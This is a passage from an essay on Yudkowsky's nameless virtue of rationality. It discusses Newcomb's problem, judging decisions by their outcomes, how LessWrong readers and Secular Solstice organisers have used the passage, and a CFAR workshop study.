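Yudkowsky admits that his case is not conclusive, and he quotes James Joyce, a philosopher who defended causal decision theory in a 1999 book. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and gets rich. Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel answers that the predictor, a psychologist in this version, knew she was the type to take the money, so the million was never there and $1,000 was the most she was going to get. She wishes she were Irene's type, since she would have been better off, but says she is wishing for "Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

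Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies only a choice Irene made, which Rachel was free to make too. "Just do the act you envy," he writes. On Joyce's account, Irene had a million waiting for her before she chose, and Rachel would have got nothing if she had copied her. Yudkowsky won't count the million as a separate advantage, because Irene had it only because the psychologist foresaw her choice. Both sides would tell Rachel to commit to refusing the smaller sum before the psychologist examined her, if she could, since her commitment would cause the million to be there. They disagree only about what she should do if she arrives uncommitted.

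Later philosophers have developed Rachel's answer. Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer decides that the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, rather than having it. Rachel did well by that standard, since she took all the money available to her, while Irene left $1,000 behind.

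The advice about envy also works only for acts. *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, applies it to beliefs that help bring about what they describe. Suppose a woman who believes she can become a millionaire becomes one, while another who believes she can become a trillionaire ends up with a hundred billion dollars. The second woman's belief is much less accurate but earns her far more money. Yudkowsky can tell Rachel to copy Irene because Rachel can take whichever boxes she likes, but the millionaire can't copy the other woman's belief in the same way, because people can't believe whatever they like. The post concludes that she may have to live with "belief envy". One commenter replied that a person who adopted a false belief on purpose would no longer be able to judge whether it was working. That is a good reason not to try, but the millionaire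 would still have less money than the other woman.

### Who is ahead?

Yudkowsky and others later worked out formal theories that recommend taking one box, among them timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) criticizes a paper on the last of these, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal, but his main complaint also applies to the 2008 essay. He doubts that one can judge a choice by how well the people who make it do. If both boxes are transparent, someone who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Someone who sees an empty box gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. In either case, taking both yields $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of person finds the million.

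Schwarz thinks that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should include this, but that a person already facing the boxes should not. He also answers the claim that Omega rewards only choices. Causal theorists will say that the payoff also depends on the contents of box B, which the chooser can't control. He concedes that he can't prove his way of measuring success is the right one.

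Sjölander complains that both sides announce winners without saying how they measure success. He proposes measuring a theory by the average payoff if a policymaker could get a whole population to follow it. Suppose the policymaker switches everyone from evidential to causal decision theory. Everyone now takes both boxes and gains $1,000, but the predictor may become more likely to expect this and leave box B empty. With Yudkowsky's sums, causal decision theory does worse if the probability of an empty box B rises by more than one in a thousand. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education wouldn't notice the switch, so causal decision theory would win. One who could read brain activity might notice, and Omega presumably would. A causal theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes, because Sjölander's measure rates a policy adopted before the prediction, and the two sides already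 agreed about that.

In another reply, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the answer depends on how the predictor works. He says a fairly good predictor could exist today if it sorted people into groups and recorded what each group tends to do. In a story he discusses, an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes only box B and wins a million. The next contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is one. Such students nearly always take both boxes, so Cassandra predicts that she will too and leaves box B empty. If the student copies the parent and takes only box B, she gets nothing.

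Neal points out that the student can work out that the box is empty, so this isn't a true Newcomb's problem. But he also recommends taking two boxes when people know too little about the predictor's method to work out what the box contains. Yudkowsky could reply that Cassandra rewards membership of a group, much as another being might reward a gene, so the student envies more than a choice. That would be consistent, but his principle would then give little guidance on the kind of predictor that people could build.

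Neal reaches a different conclusion when the predictor is almost never wrong. He thinks such a predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell while deciding whether you are the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box. If Omega works like this, a causal theorist can win the million without giving up her ritual of cognition. The argument depends on a disputed view of consciousness, though.

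### When a good gamble fails

Suppose the father takes the gamble with the 500 lives, and all of them die. He gave his daughter the best chance he could, but Yudkowsky writes in the twelfth passage that it is futile to protest that one acted with propriety. By that standard, every forecaster whose 90% forecast fails also seems to be at fault, although one in ten such forecasts should fail. People who took the passage literally would go back to choosing whatever is certain to work, which was the father's original mistake.

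Yudkowsky answers this with the word "systematically". In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he would throw out Bayesian methods only if they did systematically worse than an alternative. The LessWrong wiki's *Rationality is systematized winning*, which opens with lines from the twelfth passage, applies the same test to any cherished ritual of cognition. A single disaster doesn't show that a method does systematically worse. If 100 fathers faced the choice, each with a different group of 500, about 5,000 people would die if every father gambled and 10,000 if every father played safe.

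A forecaster can make a similar comparison. Suppose that forecasts made with 90% confidence come true 90% of the time under a good method and only 70% of the time under a bad one. A single miss is three times as likely under the bad method, which is reason to re-examine the method but hardly enough to drop it. Thirty misses in 100 forecasts would be very hard to explain as bad luck.

This clears the father, but it weakens the line about propriety. He can now say that his method was sound and his luck was bad, and that is a good defence based on propriety. The line still applies to someone who keeps losing where a known alternative wins. After three or four failures, though, it may be impossible to tell bad luck from a bad method, and anyone can use that doubt as an excuse, including whole schools of thought. One LessWrong commenter observed that Bayesians had often met problems on which their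 methods seemed to fail, and had defended the methods with a new theory or a closer analysis. He wondered whether they were correcting themselves or just making excuses.

Choices that happen only once pose a further difficulty. Nobody will ever gamble with 500 lives a hundred times. The figures of 5,000 and 10,000 deaths come from the same mathematics the father used to choose, so he can't use them to show that the mathematics was right. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more generally that "winning" gives very little guidance about what to believe or do, and that people also need principles they adopt for reasons other than results, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

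The father can partly test his judgment by counting different kinds of cases together. He won't face the gamble again, but over the years he will be 90% sure of thousands of other things, such as that it will rain or that a train will be late, and he can record how many turn out as he expected. The record could show that his probabilities are wrong, but it wouldn't help him decide whether to take one box or two, since nobody has ever met Omega.

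## How readers have quoted and used the passage

People who summarized the essay for LessWrong have interpreted the nameless virtue differently. *Virtues of rationality*, a page from the site's old wiki, describes each virtue in a few words and gives the twelfth as "The map is not the territory?", with the question mark. A later LessWrong page about virtues in general describes it as "seeking truth and not the virtues for themselves". LessWrong's separate entry on the nameless virtue gives its origin and other names in two sentences, then reprints Yudkowsky's passage.

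The later summary, "Not the virtues for themselves", fits the passage best. The Great Teacher's student could agree that the map is not the territory and still believe in a green sky, because the saying is a fact about beliefs rather than an instruction. It is also close to "the map that reflects the territory", one of the names that Yudkowsky warns may be wrong. The later summary is an instruction, and following it would have helped the forecaster who lowered her estimate in order to be humble. It would have helped the student less, because the student sincerely thought that believing the Great Teacher was the way to seek the truth, and the summary omits Yudkowsky's warning that someone's whole idea of rationality may be mistaken.

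The old wiki's editor seems to have been in a hurry. The entry for precision is just "See above", and the entry for argument is "Don't allow other's arguments to go unchallenged", although Yudkowsky's paragraph on argument is largely about letting other people correct you. The later page gets this right.

*All of a gently pricked vein's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong user page, includes the claim that the virtue of the void is above all others in rationality and "fundamentally unformalizable". This goes further than Yudkowsky, who writes only that a description of the virtue may be wrong. A person who has compared a hundred formal rules with the world and rejected them all might still find that the next one is right, but they would have little reason to try it if they were sure that no rule could be right.

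### Keeping a community on its problem

In *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, Pace (2018) explains how he chooses work that might prevent an AI catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). He advises readers to avoid topics that are fun to argue about because they are social, such as gossip about what Elon Musk said to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. He then asks what readers should do instead.

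One commenter suggested "focus on hitting the target" or "focus on technical issues", doubted that any short phrase would capture the idea, and quoted the lines about cutting the enemy and carrying the map through to the territory. The commenter attributed the name "the way of the void" to Musashi and advised against adopting it because it was too counterintuitive. (The name can also mislead people who search for it, since nostalgebraist's 2025 essay "the void" concerns AI personas and not this virtue.)

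This use changes the passage's subject from getting a wrong answer, as Yudkowsky's student does, to spending evenings on the wrong question, as Pace's gossips do. The gossips might find out exactly what Musk said to Hassabis. Their beliefs would then be accurate, so the passage alone would give them nothing to correct. To criticize them, the commenter needs the broader version of the virtue from "Something to Protect", in which a person reasons for the sake of something they care about.

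The commenter also worried about researchers getting "nerd-sniped", or absorbed in an interesting puzzle that doesn't serve their goals. Pace replied that he hadn't meant this. He thinks enjoying technical problems for their own sake can be a great way to do valuable research, and that the danger is a community that talks mostly about the people in charge of it. He argued that employees at Musk's rocket company would build fewer rockets if they spent a tenth of their time gossiping about Musk. Pace is probably right about the puzzles. A mathematician who forgets about AI for a week while she works on a proof is still trying to get the proof right, and she can ask afterwards whether it helps.

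Other commenters disagreed about what the target was. One pointed out that Musk and Hassabis have a great deal of power, so what they say to each other matters. Another answered that most people can't influence them, and that useful work on politics should feel as hard as the technical research. A third gave an example of how technical success could still miss the target. Researchers might build an AI that is content to stay in a sealed computer and only answer questions, but the world is no safer if other people have reasons to let their own AIs out. The earlier commenter's suggestions to focus on technical issues and to "focus on hitting the target" can therefore conflict, and only the second is faithful to Yudkowsky.

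### The drive to win

An unsigned and undated document, *How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations*, lists skills for researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The second skill is "Drive to Actually Win", which the list equates with the virtue of the void and with "actually aiming to cut the enemy". A researcher with this drive finds herself thinking about the problem in the shower, while one without it goes through "dutiful motions" that her deliberate, conscious mind has scripted.

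Yudkowsky objects to duty because it preserves mistakes, while the objection here is that duty gets too little work out of people. The list includes a warning that people who adopt a goal they don't instinctively care about tend to work poorly or burn out, along with advice to find a "worthy enemy" and learn to care without forcing it.

A researcher who badly wants to win may see a solution that isn't there. Another skill on the list, finding the weak point in an idea, partly guards against this. The researcher tries the idea on a standard example, looks for a failure, and then asks whether the criticism is true and whether a repair would answer it. The method is useful only if some ideas pass and others fail. The list names the wish to have "found a critique" as an enemy, much like Musashi's warning about the fighter who thinks only of hitting the other sword.

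The list's authorship is unknown. It credits notes to "Anna", "Eliezer" and "Val", which suggests a connection to people around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organization that teaches thinking skills at workshops. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) describes a recommended grant of $111,757 to Salamon, CFAR's executive director and cofounder, for "Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community". The list would suit that project, but this doesn't prove that it came from there, and there is no evidence of how many researchers used it.

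### A text to sing

One reader who loved "Twelve Virtues" rewrote it as verse that fits the tune of "Amazing Grace" or "The House of the Rising Sun". The reader suggested it for the Secular Solstice and wondered whether the stanza on the nameless virtue should be a chorus, repeated after each of the other eleven as a reminder that this virtue comes before the others.

*What is Solstice?* (Speyer, 2024) describes the Secular Solstice as a holiday by and for rationalists that began as an attempt to match religious winter gatherings "without compromising on truth". The likeness to a religious service is plain to attendees. In *What Exactly Are We Doing Here?*, Beal opens a Solstice speech by asking why secular humanists have come to a building meant for religious services to hold readings and sing together.

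The text warns against believing a teacher's words, but readers may have come to treat it as a teacher's words. Yudkowsky quoted it early on as scripture, and readers have since supplied a hymn and a mnemonic made from the virtues' initials. These uses don't show that anyone has stopped thinking, but an exchange in the comments under the essay is better evidence of that. A reader asked whether it was true that people who don't seek perfection in an art "will halt before taking [their] first steps". The reply was that any finite number of steps is as little as none compared with the steps of someone who never stops. The reader objected that a very high level of achievement must count as more than a first step. The reader was then given another line from the essay, "Life is not graded on a curve", and advised to reread the paragraph on humility.

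The reader had asked about people who learn an art, and many competent pianists never sought perfection. The defender instead checked one of Yudkowsky's sentences against another, much as the student relies on the Great Teacher's own authority to judge the Great Teacher. Another reader called the line hyperbole.

One commenter compared a proverb in the essay with actual trees. Under empiricism, Yudkowsky asks, "What tree nourishes us without fruit?", and clearly expects the answer to be none. The commenter took the question literally and listed the sugar maple for its sap, cinnamon trees for their bark, and the moringa for its edible leaves. The answer is a joke and doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point about prediction.

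The best argument for the chorus is that people forget. The forecaster who trimmed her estimate knew that she wanted an accurate number, but she didn't think of that while she was trying to be humble. A chorus after the verse on humility would connect humility to accuracy, and people do learn rules by repeating them. But singers can repeat a line about looking at the sky for years without looking up, and they couldn't tell from the song that they had failed to.

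*Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* is an organizer's account of an evening that opened with a talk on the "Virtue of Darkness", which is not one of Yudkowsky's twelve, and an exercise in revising a probability by Bayes' rule. The organizer thought most of those present had never made such a calculation. They took longer than expected, but they all completed it. In such an exercise, unlike in a chorus, people can find out that they have made a mistake.

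### Do people reason better after training?

CFAR tried to answer part of the question of whether any of this changes how people think. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared people's survey answers from about a week before a four-day CFAR workshop with their answers roughly a year after it. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 (69%) filled in the second. They had attended between February 2014 and April 2015, and their average age was about 27. The study had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year.

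Some of the changes in the table are measured in standard deviations. A rise of 0.45 would take an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original group.

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | +0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | +0.34 | Yes |
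| Happiness | +0.19 | Yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | +0.19 | No |
| Income | +0.05 | No |

Participants said they now found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but probably not most of it. Conscientiousness, for example, rose by 0.24, while people of that age normally gain about 0.03 a year. If participants had been steadily improving for other reasons, those who answered after a longer gap would have improved more, but they had not. People who had gained nothing may have been less willing to answer, so Keys kept contacting people from the last two workshops who had not answered, until 42 of 48 had replied. The average effect in that group was the same as in the whole sample. People may also have signed up when they felt stuck and would have recovered without a workshop, which is harder to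 rule out.

The tests of reasoning are the measures closest to the nameless virtue, and they show very little. Keys included tests of overconfidence and two other common biases, but the participants as a whole showed no significant bias on any of the three, so the study could hardly detect an improvement. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Many people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

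To avoid practice effects, Keys gave the puzzle to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. In the first group 34% got it right, compared with 43% in the second. With about 120 answers in all, chance could easily produce a gap of nine points, so the result doesn't show whether the workshops improved this kind of reasoning.

The largest effect in the table has a different weakness. Participants rated how regularly they did things like planning for obstacles, and Keys suspects that the workshops also taught them that they ought to do these things. Some may have learned which answer a rational person gives without changing their habits. Self-reports can't easily distinguish them from participants who did change, which is the distinction Yudkowsky's passage is about. Keys was also collecting reports from two friends of each participant, which would help.

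On LessWrong, Dan of CFAR, presumably Keys, described the personality and well-being scales as mainly "a sanity check on whether the workshop is doing something". The study supports about that much. It doesn't isolate the effect of the nameless virtue, because participants also learned many techniques, made friends and spent four days among people who cared about thinking well. To find out what the reminder adds, someone would have to teach the same techniques to two groups, give only one of them the reminder, and score both on questions with known answers.
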